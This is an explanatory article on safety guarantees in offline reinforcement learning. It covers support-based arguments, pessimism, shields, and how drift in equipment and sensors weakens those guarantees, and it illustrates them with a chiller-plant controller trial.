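# Safety guarantees from fixed training data when the world changes

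## Why would staying close to its training data make a system safe?

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a rule for choosing actions from a fixed record of past actions and their outcomes, without running new trials. Engineers use it where trial and error would be expensive or dangerous. For example, the operators of a large office building might have three years of logs from its chillers, with temperatures, pump speeds and valve settings for every five minutes, and want a program that cools the building with less electricity. A bad experiment could overheat a server room or wreck a compressor, so the program learns only from the logs.

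There is a simple argument for calling such a program safe. The operators never let the plant get into a dangerous state, and the program does only what the operators have done before, so it will not get the plant into a dangerous state either. This argument has an exact form supported by theorems, but it depends on the plant behaving as it did during the years the logs cover.

Jiang and Xie (2025) make the broader case for learning from logs in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*. When patients, students or customers are part of the environment, an accurate simulator is hard to build, and a program that learns by trial and error can do harm early on, when it has learned little about the effects of its actions. Logging normal operation, by contrast, does not change how people make decisions.

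### States, actions and support

A state, $s$, describes the plant at one moment, including temperatures, loads and the weather outside. An action, $a$, is something the controller can set, such as a pump speed. A policy, $\pi$, is the rule that chooses an action in each state. The transition probabilities, $P(s' \mid s, a)$, give the chance of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. A reward scores each step, here perhaps by the electricity saved. Together these make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

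A policy's value is its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor $\gamma$, a number just below 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% as much as an immediate one. The effective planning horizon is then about $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$ steps, or a little over eight hours for a controller that acts every five minutes.

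The dataset is a list of transitions, each with a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. The behaviour policy is whatever chose those actions, in this case the human operators. The theory treats each state-action pair in the dataset as a random draw from a data distribution $\mu(s,a)$, and each next state as a draw from $P$. The support is the set of pairs to which $\mu$ gives positive probability. Because it depends on the state as well as the action, switching off every pump may be routine on cold nights and still lie outside the support during a heatwave.

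Support is a yes-or-no matter. The coverage ratio adds a quantity. Let $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the share of its discounted time that a policy spends at a pair. The ratio is then

$$C = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}.$$

If the learned policy spends 20% of its time at a pair that makes up 2% of the log, the ratio is 10. If the policy visits a pair that $\mu$ never produces, the ratio is infinite. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) applies this measure to the best possible policy. Its lowest value is 1, and a value near 1 means that the log looks like an expert's work, which a program could simply imitate.

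Comparing whole sequences of actions, rather than state-action pairs, can require far more data, as Jiang and Xie show. If a new policy is twice as likely as the operators to take its chosen action at each step, then its typical 20-step sequence is $2^{20}$, or about a million, times more likely under the new policy than under the old one. An estimate that relies on matching sequences needs an amount of data proportional to that ratio. The Markov assumption removes this problem because every visit to a state provides information about it, whatever came before. A learner can therefore combine a reading from the first summer with one from the third, but only because $P$ is assumed not to change over time.

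### Why untried actions look attractive

A naive learner uses the logs to estimate each action's value and picks the action with the highest estimate. The estimates are close to the true values for actions with many records, but scatter widely above and below them for rare actions. For actions with no records, they depend on how the fitting method extrapolates. Because the learner picks the highest estimate, it ends up choosing overestimated actions. A learner that could experiment would try the overestimated action, get a poor result and lower its estimate, but an offline learner never receives that correction. The error also spreads, because the learner computes the value of each state from the values of the states that follow it.

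The standard way of estimating $P$ by counting shows how this happens. A pair with no record gives the learner nothing to count, so the method that Chen and colleagues describe assigns equal probability to every state in the model. Without further precautions, the learner would rate an untried valve setting as though it led to an average state of the plant, which would look like an improvement whenever the plant was in a bad state.

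Having just one record of an action can be worse than having none. In an example from the same monograph, action 1 earns 1 on average and action 2 earns 0, with random noise of standard deviation 1 on each reading. The log records action 2 exactly once and action 1 every other time. The single reading for action 2 is above 1 about 16% of the time, and more records of action 1 don't change this. Chen and colleagues prove that the naive choice loses at least 0.075 in expectation, however long the log is.

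The remedy is pessimism: assume poor results wherever the data are thin. In practice the learner subtracts a penalty from each estimate before comparing them. With $A$ actions, $n$ records of the action in question and a permitted failure probability $\delta$, the penalty is

$$b = \sqrt{\frac{2\log(4A/\delta)}{n}}.$$

For two actions and $\delta = 0.1$, the penalty is $2.96/\sqrt{n}$, which is 2.96 for an action with one record, 0.30 with a hundred, and 0.03 with ten thousand. If the log holds 10,000 records of action 1 and one of action 2, action 1's penalised score is about 0.97. The single reading of action 2 would have to exceed 3.9 to beat it, which happens less than once in 20,000 logs.

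In a problem with many states the same penalty enters each step of the value calculation:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \max\Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') - b(s,a),\; 0 \Big\}.$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated value of an action, $V(s')$ is the value of the best action in the next state, and $\hat P$ is the estimate of $P$ from the counts. Because $V(s')$ includes penalties from later steps, even an action with thousands of records loses value if it leads to states with few. The learner therefore avoids both unrecorded actions and recorded actions that lead to unrecorded states.

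Chen and colleagues trace this method to work from 2021. They show that, in the case without states, the loss from the pessimistic choice shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{C/N}$, where $C$ is the coverage ratio and $N$ is the size of the log. A coverage ratio of 10 therefore requires ten times as much data as a ratio of 1 to reach the same loss.

### The argument in four premises

With these terms the support-based safety argument can take an exact form:

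1. The data contain only safe states.
2. The policy stays in the support of the data.
3. The world at deployment has the transition probabilities that produced the data.
4. The sensors mean what they meant then.

It follows that the policy visits only safe states.

A designer can work on premise 1 directly, by relying on careful operators or deleting unsafe records. Pessimism addresses premise 2, though only with high probability. Premises 3 and 4 are easy to overlook because they are built into the notation. The theory uses the same $P$ for the world that produced the log and the world where the policy runs. It also uses $s$ for the actual condition of the plant, but a controller has only sensor readings. If a thermometer reads two degrees low, an overheated room can look like one of the safe rooms in the log.

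### The survival instinct

An odd result provides evidence that pessimism does keep policies in the support. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained policies on standard logs from simulated robots after replacing the true rewards with wrong ones. They set every reward to zero in one version, set each to a random number between 0 and 1 in another, and reversed the sign of the true reward in a third, so that good behaviour earned a penalty.

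The table gives results for ATAC, a pessimistic algorithm, on two robots. The hopper has to move forward without falling over, and the half-cheetah has to run. A score of 100 means expert performance.

| Reward used in training | Hopper: score | Hopper: steps before the run ends (limit 1,000) | Half-cheetah: score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the logged behaviour itself) | 44.3 | 457.2 | 64.4 |
| True reward | 84.8 | 808.4 | 91.5 |
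| Zero | 94.0 | 999.7 | 46.4 |
| Random | 92.3 | 998.9 | 44.9 |
| Negated | 91.5 | 997.6 | 41.0 |

The hopper learned to stay upright from rewards that held no information about staying upright, or the wrong information. Li and colleagues attribute this to the fact that each recording stops when the hopper falls, so the long recordings come from runs that went well. A pessimistic learner gives the lowest value to places where the recordings stop, so it prefers actions that the recordings follow for a long time, a tendency they call the survival instinct. The half-cheetah recordings, however, all last 1,000 steps whether the running is good or bad, so staying close to them does not favour good running. With the wrong rewards, the half-cheetah policy performed worse than the behaviour it had learned from.

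Two choices in the experiments matter if the result is used as a safety argument. First, before training on wrong rewards, Li and colleagues deleted the transitions in which a robot fell. If they had kept them, the fallen state would have belonged to the support, and a policy could have stayed in the support by lying on the ground. The result therefore depended on Premise 1. Second, they chose each algorithm's degree of pessimism using test runs in the simulator, scored with the true reward. An engineer who has only logs cannot do that, and performance is sensitive to this setting. Conservative Q-learning, a widely used pessimistic algorithm, scored 81.4 on a walking robot with true rewards and 2.0 with zero rewards, even after tuning.

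The theory behind the experiments bounds the chance of leaving the support. For a learned policy $\hat\pi$,

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr\big(\hat\pi \text{ has left the support by step } t\big) \le \iota,$$

where $\iota$ is a small number that falls towards zero as the algorithm becomes more pessimistic and the log grows. The left side is a weighted average, and the weights fade with time. Since the chance of having left can only rise with $t$, the inequality caps it at $\iota/\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\iota = 0.01$, the cap is 2.7% at step 100 and 20% at step 300. From step 459 it exceeds 100% and rules nothing out. For the chiller controller that is 38 hours. A longer reach takes a smaller $\iota$ or a $\gamma$ closer to 1, and hence more data or more pessimism.

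Li and colleagues conclude from this bound that offline reinforcement learning is "intrinsically safe" when the data are safe. Their exact claim is that if the data cover only safe states, and some safe policy exists that never leaves the support of the data, then the learned policy visits only safe states with high probability, even though the algorithm is given no definition of safety.

They tested the claim on 16 datasets from Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated tasks in which unsafe behaviour incurs a cost. They deleted every transition with a cost and trained on the rest. ATAC stayed within the cost limit on nine datasets, including one where its cost equalled the limit. On the four "circle" tasks, its cost was between 2.8 and 6 times the limit. Li and colleagues suspect that it is hard to learn a safe policy from those datasets, and most of the specialised safety algorithms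 in the comparison also exceeded the limit there. Removing the unsafe transitions did not make every policy safe, even though the simulator had not changed between logging and testing.

The probability in the bound is calculated under $P$, the transition probabilities that produced the log, so it describes how often the policy would leave the support if those probabilities still held. Li and colleagues acknowledge assuming that the dataset comes from the same decision process that the policy will face, and they call this assumption compatibility. Their experiments replace the rewards but leave the transitions alone, so they show robustness to a wrong goal but not to a change in the transitions, such as when a compressor loses a tenth of its capacity.

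### Guardians and shields

Medical researchers make the support-based argument explicitly. In *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) learned a treatment policy for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from the records of 18,923 intensive-care stays. Every four hours, the policy sets the doses of intravenous fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. Their method, OGSRL, uses a classifier called the guardian to draw a tight boundary around the recorded pairs of patient state and treatment. The learner considers only policies that rarely cross this boundary. Yan and colleagues reason that the records reflect what clinicians do, so a policy that stays inside the boundary follows accepted practice.

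They do not rely on that reasoning alone. The records may include unsafe treatment, which would make premise 1 false, so they add explicit limits of at least 92% oxygen saturation and a minimum urine output.

The guardian restricts states as well as actions, and their comparison suggests why it should. Conservative Q-learning penalises untried treatments, but its policies still led simulated patients into conditions outside the range of the records. The guardian made a large difference to methods that plan with a learned model of the patient. One such method earned an average reward of 7.7 without the guardian and 111 with it, against 73.5 for the clinicians. Estimated mortality under the guarded policy was 1.4%, against 6.3% for the clinicians' decisions. Both mortality figures are estimates from past records, and no patient received the policy's treatments. However, adding the guardian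 to conservative Q-learning raised estimated mortality from 4.9% to 5.5%.

The accompanying theorem guarantees that, with a chosen high probability, patient and treatment stay inside the region of the data for a fixed number of steps. This guarantee is weaker than it looks because it depends mainly on the shape of the boundary, a polynomial whose degree must be high enough. Yan and colleagues prove that a suitable degree exists but do not say what it is. The stated data requirement is small, since 13 samples meet it with a 5% allowance for error in the boundary and a margin of 0.01 in its calibration. In the experiments, they replace the polynomial with a simpler method based on distances between records.

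In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) take a different approach and use a dataset to build a shield, a filter that removes dangerous actions before a policy can choose them. Building a shield normally requires a correct model of the world. Their method instead requires the dataset, a list of unsafe states, a list of target states, and knowledge of which transitions are possible, though not of how likely they are. The dataset can include unsafe states.

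The method first uses the counts in the log to compute an interval for every transition probability, wide enough that all the intervals together contain the true values with, say, 90% probability. For each action, it then finds the least favourable probabilities within those intervals and calculates the chance of reaching a target without first passing through an unsafe state. The shield permits the action only if this worst-case chance exceeds a threshold, which was 80% in three of the four test problems and 99% in the fourth. The shield applies the threshold separately in each state and does not count earlier risks, so the total risk over a long run can be higher than the threshold suggests.

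They combine the shield with an older technique, safe policy improvement, in which "safe" means only that the new policy's reward is, with high probability, not much lower than the old one's. Where there is little data, the version they use copies the old policy. Copying protects people only if the old policy was safe, and the shield removes the need for that assumption.

In simulation, the shield helped most where data were scarce. In a maze with two randomly moving ghosts, the worst 1% of runs with the shield beat the average run without it at every dataset size. In randomly generated problems with many traps, policies learned from the smallest datasets scored slightly below zero even with the shield, which means they sometimes fell into a trap.

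The guarantee covers the decision process that generated the data, and Galesloot and colleagues tested each policy in that same process. The width of the intervals is again proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of records. In a model with 800 possible transitions, the margin on each side is 0.22 after 100 records of a pair and 0.022 after 10,000. The formula doesn't include the age of the records, so 10,000 records give the same interval whether they date from last month or from before the plant's last overhaul.

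## Which steps of the argument fail when the world changes, and how fast?

A chiller plant keeps changing after its log ends. Scale builds up in the condenser, a tenant fills a floor with servers, or a technician replaces a temperature probe with one from another manufacturer. Any of these changes can break the support-based safety argument, though they don't all break the same premise, and some can't be detected from the controller's choices.

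### Changed results, new states and changed sensors

Suppose that on warm afternoons the operators always ran the condenser pump at 60% speed, and the refrigerant pressure stayed well below the limit at which the compressor shuts down. The learned policy does the same. Once scale coats the condenser tubes, the same pump speed in the same conditions lets the pressure climb to the limit. The premise that transition probabilities stay the same is now false, but the policy still took a recorded action in a recorded state. A program that compares each choice with the log therefore detects nothing unusual until the pressure is already too high.

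Sometimes such a program finds nothing even afterwards. If the data contain only safe states and the plant stays among them, it is safe whatever its transition probabilities are. But many guarantees allow a small risk, or cap a running total such as the hours a server room spends above 26 degrees. A change can break these guarantees without producing any new states if it makes the worst recorded states more frequent. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately makes this kind of change in a clinical simulator. Impossible transitions stay impossible and the other probabilities change only mildly at each step, but over many steps these changes can add up to a different mix of patient states.

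In other cases the plant enters a state that does not appear in the log. A record heatwave, for example, might bring an outdoor temperature of 43 degrees with every chiller at full load. The log contains no actions for that state, so pessimism is little help there, because a pessimistic learner rates every untried action as poor. Pessimism also cannot reliably keep the plant out of unfamiliar states, because the learner used the old transition probabilities to predict which actions lead to them.

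A policy can also leave the data when the plant has not changed, by choosing an action that nobody logged. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) treat this as a data coverage problem, not as evidence of a changed environment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise lists "support mismatch" and "deployment drift" separately. More pessimism or a broader log can deal with a coverage gap, but neither corrects for a change that comes after the log ends.

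When the meaning of sensor readings changes, an unfamiliar state can look familiar. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of a robot that starts on the left 70% of the time and has a camera that shows the correct side. Then the robot's starting position changes, so that it starts on the left only 30% of the time, and at the same time the camera begins to mirror its image. The camera still shows "left" 70% of the time, so the statistics of the images are unchanged, although every image now means the opposite. The error may stay hidden until the robot moves and its image moves in the wrong direction. None of the studies that Wibowo and colleagues mapped tests this kind of change.

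Wibowo and colleagues divide each step of interaction into five parts that can change: the starting state, the observation, the transition, the reward and the implementation of the policy. Changes to the implementation and the reward can also damage the safety argument. If engineers compress a policy's neural network to fit a cheap controller, rounding can change the policy's choices and take it outside the data's support, even if the plant hasn't changed. If a new regulation lowers the permitted room temperature, states that counted as safe in the log become unsafe. In the benchmarks and grid-world experiments that Wibowo and colleagues examine, the ranking of learning methods depends on which part changes, so a policy that copes with one kind of change may fail under another.

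### Causes and shapes of drift

Moving obstacles cause drift only when the rule they follow changes. Wibowo and colleagues describe obstacles that always advance one cell per step. The robot keeps meeting new scenes, but a log of how the obstacles move stays valid. Drift begins when the obstacles start to move two cells at a time, or at random.

*Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) classifies drift by its cause. Passive drift comes from outside factors, active drift comes from the system's own actions, and hybrid drift combines the two. Automated healthcare is one of its examples of hybrid drift, because healthcare infrastructure changes over the decades and the public's health also changes in response to earlier treatments.

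They use a toy robot that does one task a day to show what goes wrong when these causes are confused. Walking earns a reward of 8 and running earns 10, but each run wears the motors and lowers all later rewards by a small percentage. Suppose it is 1%. Running still earns 25% more than walking on any given day, so a method that attributes the decline to outside causes keeps choosing to run. Over 100 days it earns about 634, whereas walking every day would have earned 800. Active drift also limits what a fixed log can show, because the wear it records resulted from the operators' choices, not from the actions the new policy would take.

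The shape of drift also matters. *Modular Parallel Manipulator for Long-Term Soft Robotic Data Collection* (Chin, Majidi and Gupta, 2024) distinguishes gradual trends such as material degradation, sudden events such as damage or part replacement, and cycles such as day and night. It shows a soft foam manipulator repeating a fixed pushing motion until sunlight has aged the foam so much that the task fails.

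Cause and shape are independent of each other, as some possible changes in the chiller plant show:

| | Sudden | Gradual | Recurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | A tenant installs a floor of servers | Scale builds up in the condenser | Shops in the building open late every December |
| Active | Frequent restarts burn out a motor | Hard running wears the compressor | Tenants plug in heaters whenever the controller lets winter mornings run cold |

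Under recurring drift, a record's age is a poor guide to its value. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, survey systems that adapt from their recent history without retraining. They write that this evidence "has a lifetime" and can mislead the system after a change, then become useful again when the old conditions return. After a repair in the chiller plant, last week's data may be worthless and data from before the fault may be good again.

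### How fast the risk can grow

The damage that a change can do depends on its size. A common measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Let $\eta$ be its largest value over all state-action pairs:

$$\eta = \max_{s,a}\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{s'} \big|P_{\text{new}}(s' \mid s,a) - P_{\text{old}}(s' \mid s,a)\big|.$$

The probability of any set of next states can then change by at most $\eta$. If $\eta = 0.001$ and an action used to have a 2% chance of overheating a room within five minutes, the chance is now between 1.9% and 2.1%.

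To see how this builds up over many steps, imagine two copies of the plant, one with the old transition probabilities and one with the new. They start in the same state and run under the same policy. While they are in the same state, the policy picks the same action in both, using the same random numbers if it is a random policy. The two distributions of the next state overlap by at least $1-\eta$. It is therefore possible to draw the two next states jointly so that they coincide with probability at least $1-\eta$, a device that mathematicians call a coupling. The chance that the copies are still together after $H$ steps is at least $(1-\eta)^H$. An unsafe event can happen in the new plant and not in the old one only if the copies have parted, so

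$$\Pr\nolimits_{\text{new}}(\text{unsafe within } H \text{ steps}) \;\le\; \Pr\nolimits_{\text{old}}(\text{unsafe within } H \text{ steps}) + 1-(1-\eta)^H,$$

and the added term is never more than $H\eta$.

Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove a general version of this result for Markov chains. A decision process becomes a Markov chain once its policy is fixed. Their bound holds for any event over a limited number of steps, such as reaching a failure state within 100 steps, and they show that no smaller bound holds in general.

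Suppose a chiller controller acts every five minutes and has a 1% risk of an unsafe event over 100 steps, or a little over eight hours. If $\eta = 0.001$, then $H\eta = 0.1$, and the risk can rise to 11%. A real change can come close to this bound. If the change consists of a constant 0.001 chance per step of jumping straight to failure, the chance of at least one such jump in 100 steps is $1 - 0.999^{100}$, or 9.5%, so a change that is negligible over five minutes can make the risk over a working day about ten times higher.

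The allowed increase grows with the length of the run. A week of five-minute steps is 2,016 steps, and with the same $\eta$ the exact form allows an increase of 87 percentage points. Keeping the increase over a week below 4 points would require an $\eta$ of about 0.00002. Step length also matters, since a controller that acts every minute takes five times as many steps, but each step is shorter and less normally changes during it.

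The same reasoning gives a bound for discounted time. By step $t$ the copies have parted with probability at most $t\eta$. Weighting each step by $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ gives

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, t\eta = \frac{\eta\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

The share of discounted time spent in any set of states, including the unsafe ones, can change by at most this amount, which is 0.099 when $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\eta = 0.001$. *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* (Hossain, Basher and colleagues, 2026) proves the equivalent result for a policy that its owners have approved and frozen.

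The discounted bound becomes too generous for large changes, because it keeps adding $\eta$ at every step, as if copies that had already parted could part again. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\eta = 0.02$ it gives 1.98, which is more than the whole of the time. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, avoid this by tracking how much the old and new distributions still overlap. In terms of time shares their result is

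$$\frac{\eta\gamma}{1-\gamma+\eta\gamma},$$

which is 0.66 in that case and 0.090 for $\eta = 0.001$. They show that it cannot be improved, using a world with one good state and one bad state. In the old version the system stays in the good state for ever, and in the new version it falls into the bad state with probability $\eta$ at each step and never returns. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites their result as a reason to look for progress in how models learn, and not in tighter analysis of this kind.

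The discounted form also shows what drift does to the survival-instinct bound, which keeps the weighted chance of leaving the support below a small number $\iota$. In the changed world the limit becomes

$$\iota + \frac{\eta\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\iota = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\eta = 0.001$, the drift term is about ten times the original limit. A longer log and more pessimism shrink only the first term.

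### A guarantee with an expiry date

If drift is gradual and its speed has a known ceiling, the bound gives a guarantee an expiry date. Suppose that $\eta$ is zero on the day the log ends and grows by 0.0001 a day. The operators accept a risk of up to 5% over 100 steps, and the risk in the old plant was 1%. The number of days until the bound reaches the accepted risk is

$$\frac{0.05 - 0.01}{100 \times 0.0001} = 4.$$

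| Days since the log ended | $\eta$ | Risk limit from $H\eta$ | Risk limit from the exact form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 2% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 0.0004 | 5% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 11% | 10.5% |
| 30 | 0.003 | 31% | 27% |
| 100 | 0.01 | none | 64% |

Using the exact form would extend the guarantee by only two hours. If the drift were a tenth as fast, the guarantee would last 40 days.

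The expiry date is the last day on which the bound supports the guarantee. The lapse itself may come later, since the true risk can stay below 5% for years if the changes happen to be harmless. The calculation also depends on how the conditions drift. A sudden event such as a burnt-out motor can end the guarantee on any day, without warning. With recurring drift, $\eta$ may shrink again as old conditions return, so a guarantee from last summer's data could expire in autumn and become valid again the following June.

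### Why support is fragile

A limit on risk weakens gradually as $\eta$ grows, but a claim that something never happens can fail as soon as $\eta$ is above zero. Suppose a pump setting never tripped the compressor in the old plant and now trips it once in a thousand uses. The added risk over $H$ steps is still at most $H\eta$, but the claim that the setting never trips the compressor is now false. It would also be false if the setting tripped the compressor only once in a billion uses.

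Several quantities in the theory become infinite when this happens. The coverage ratio becomes infinite if the new outcome takes the policy to an unrecorded state-action pair, and any bound that grows with the ratio then no longer limits anything. Relative entropy, a common measure of the difference between two distributions, can also become infinite. Under the definition in *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kuhn and Sutter, 2025), it is infinite whenever one distribution gives positive probability to an outcome that has zero probability under the other. A method that allows only for changes within some finite relative entropy of the old world therefore rules out new outcomes.

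Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, call this problem "the curse of support shift". Their example has a good state, a bad state and two actions. In the training world, a system that starts in the good state always stays there. In the changed world, it can fall into the bad state with a small probability $\rho$. One action gives a better chance of returning to the good state, but the system can't learn which one in training because it never visits the bad state. Lu and colleagues prove that, in the worse of two such worlds, any learner has a loss proportional to $\rho$ in every round of training, however long it trains.

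Their theorem concerns learners that can experiment in the training world. A learner with only a fixed log from the good state does no better, because the log contains the same uninformative experience. Lu and colleagues note that a log with good coverage of the changed world would solve the problem. That solution is hard to reconcile with the support-based argument, whose first premise requires data that contain only safe states and therefore no examples of how to recover from an unsafe one.

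Training data can also miss a state that is in the support. Lu and colleagues modify their example so that the training system does fall into the bad state, but with probability $2^{-H}$, which is about one in a million for $H = 20$. Every state is now in the support, but a log of a hundred thousand steps would probably contain no visit to the bad state. If drift then raises the probability to one in a thousand, the support does not change, yet the policy meets a state it has learned nothing about.

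### Limits of the bound

The coupling bound is a worst case because it assumes that all the probability that moves goes to the worst possible outcome. Many changes are neutral, and some make a plant safer. For example, a new compressor with more capacity may make $\eta$large but reduce the risk. The bound also assumes that the policy is at the most affected state-action pair at every step. Only the pairs that the policy visits matter, so a fault in a backup pump that the policy never starts adds no risk.

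Total variation also ignores how far apart two outcomes are. Suppose a room's temperature after five minutes is normally distributed with a standard deviation of half a degree, and drift raises the mean by a tenth of a degree. Tenants would not notice the change, but $\eta$ is about 0.08, and after 100 steps even the exact form of the bound allows risk to rise by more than 99 percentage points. The bound is most useful where states are coarse, such as "running" and "tripped". For smoothly varying systems, Lobel and Parr point to earlier bounds based on other measures of similarity.

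The larger difficulty is that nobody can calculate the present $\eta$ from the old data, because $\eta$ is a difference between two worlds and the log covers only one of them. A log that spans several years may show how fast the plant drifted in the past, but an expiry date based on that speed assumes that the drift will continue in the same way. Chandak and colleagues note that if changes are arbitrary, it may be impossible to say anything useful about a policy's future performance, even when every change comes from outside. Their own method assumes that the way the world changes stays fixed.

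New data reveal $\eta$ only slowly. Bian and Abate consider an observer who knows both worlds completely, watches one run from a world chosen by a coin toss, and has to guess which world it came from. With $\eta = 0.001$ and a run of 100 steps, the observer can guess correctly at most 54.8% of the time. A change of that size can raise the risk over the same 100 steps from 1% to more than 10%.

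## What do ageing equipment and drifting sensors do to old data?

In 2021 DeepMind and Google tested a learned controller in two working chiller plants with Trane Technologies, which supplies building control systems. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the trial and how the plants came to differ from their historical data.

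### A trial in two chiller plants

One plant cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other served a building with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Engineers had programmed both with fixed rules for switching equipment on and for choosing temperatures and flows. The learned controller took over these choices, reading 50 sensor values and picking 12 settings every five minutes. The goal was to use less electricity while staying within 59 limits on the settings and 24 on later sensor readings.

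The engineers had less than a year of logs from the rule-based controller. Fixed rules always respond to the same conditions in the same way, so many settings hardly varied in the log. Neural networks trained on it often predicted energy use from the conditions alone. Their predictions were accurate but didn't help in choosing a setting. The support-based argument is also of little use with a log like this, because the log's support has roughly one action per state. A policy that stayed strictly inside that support would copy the rules and save no energy.

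Luo and colleagues therefore combined pessimism with some experimentation. Ten networks predicted the effect of each candidate setting, and the controller rated a setting lower when their predictions disagreed. In 5% of its decisions, it instead favoured promising settings on which the networks disagreed, to learn more. The team retrained the networks every day on the data collected so far. They eventually left out the rule-based controller's records, which were about ten times as numerous as the new ones, because they lacked variety, not because they were old.

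Each test lasted three months, with the learned controller and the rules running the plant on alternate days. The analysis left out the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other than the rules, which engineers had tuned beforehand. It kept sensor readings within their limits most of the time, about as often as the rules did. If it broke a limit by more than a set tolerance, or found no permissible setting, the rules took over.

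### Fouling, cleaning and new software

Fouling is the buildup of mineral scale, biofilm, dirt and corrosion on a chiller's heat exchangers, which reduces the chiller's capacity over months to years. Cleaning the exchangers restores its efficiency immediately.

A model of the cooling system at Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, shows what fouling does to a prediction. Jadhav and Liu (2026), in *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, calibrated the model on 47,186 records from 2023. For the exchangers that pass heat to the cooling-tower water, it uses

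$$Q = \varepsilon\, C\, (T_{\text{hot}} - T_{\text{cold}}),$$

where $Q$ is the rate of heat transfer, $C$ is the smaller of the two water streams' heat capacity rates, and $T_{\text{hot}}$ and $T_{\text{cold}}$ are the temperatures at which the streams enter. The effectiveness $\varepsilon$ is a constant 0.75. Suppose fouling lowers it to 0.70. Moving the same heat at the same flow then takes a temperature difference 7% larger, so a gap of 10 degrees becomes 10.7. A model that keeps $\varepsilon$ at 0.75 will still predict 10.

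This error matters more once a controller optimises the flow. Jadhav and Liu calculate that Frontier normally pumps 2.9 times the minimum flow needed to stay within its temperature limits. The surplus wastes electricity, but it also provides a margin that can absorb some fouling. A controller that cuts the flow close to the calculated minimum removes that margin, so its safety depends on the effectiveness not having changed since the logs were recorded.

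If a controller could measure fouling, the degree of fouling would be part of the state, and the transition probabilities could stay fixed. The log would then have to cover each degree of fouling under many loads and kinds of weather. But a log of less than a year may cover only part of the time between two cleanings.

The software between the controller and the machines can change too. In the trial, a separate program turned the controller's chosen settings into commands for the equipment, and engineers changed this program several times. After such a change, the same recorded action may have a different effect even though the equipment is the same, which for the learner is a change in transition probabilities.

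Luo and colleagues concluded that historical data were not enough to train a good controller, partly because the old actions varied so little and the plant kept changing. Daily retraining helps with both problems, but slowly. The plant produces about 300 records a day, so after 60 days, one new day makes up 1.6% of the total. If training weights every record equally, the networks will take weeks to reflect a newly cleaned exchanger, unless the engineers also drop some old records.

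Drift also limited what the trial could show about the controller's design. The savings grew over time, but Luo and colleagues could not separate the effects of three possible causes: more data, software fixes, and autumn weather that left more room for savings. They also could not test their individual design choices, because each comparison would have required running two versions of the controller side by side through a wide range of conditions. They list eight measures they took to deal with practical problems. Testing these one at a time in three-month trials would take two years, long enough for the chillers to foul noticeably.

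### A sensor that reads low

Temperature sensors also drift from their calibration, and their readings jump when a technician recalibrates them. Luo and colleagues saw this by comparing two sensors, one at a chiller's outlet and one in the shared supply pipe. When only that chiller is running, both measure nearly the same water, so their readings should agree. In the trial they often disagreed, though this did not show which sensor was wrong, and in one case the relationship between them shifted abruptly after a recalibration.

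Suppose chilled water must stay at or below 44°F (6.7°C). The sensor was accurate when the log was made but now reads 1.5°F low. The log contains readings from 41°F to 44°F, and the controller checks each reading against the limit and against the range in the log.

| True water temperature | Sensor reading | Limit check | Support check | Within the true limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43°F | 41.5°F | Pass | Pass | Yes |
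| 44°F | 42.5°F | Pass | Pass | Yes |
| 45°F | 43.5°F | Pass | Pass | No |
| 45.5°F | 44°F | Pass | Pass | No |
| 46°F | 44.5°F | Fail | Fail | No |

Water at 45°F is a degree too warm, but the sensor reads 43.5°F, which passes both checks. Pessimism doesn't help, because the log has many records at 43.5°F and the penalty there is small. The fourth premise, that sensor readings still correspond to the same physical conditions as when the data were collected, is false here.

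Engineers use support checks of this kind. In *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), a program that proposes changes to Frontier's cooling first checks that the resulting states lie inside the training distribution, which protects against proposals that take the model beyond its data. However, the check compares new sensor readings with old ones, not with the actual state of the water.

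An energy-saving policy can turn occasional breaches of the temperature limit into a constant one. Warmer water takes less electricity to produce, so the policy saves the most electricity by holding the reading right at the 44°F limit. Because the sensor reads 1.5°F low, the water then stays at 45.5°F all day. Cautious operators who aimed for a reading of 42°F would have kept it at 43.5°F, still within the limit.

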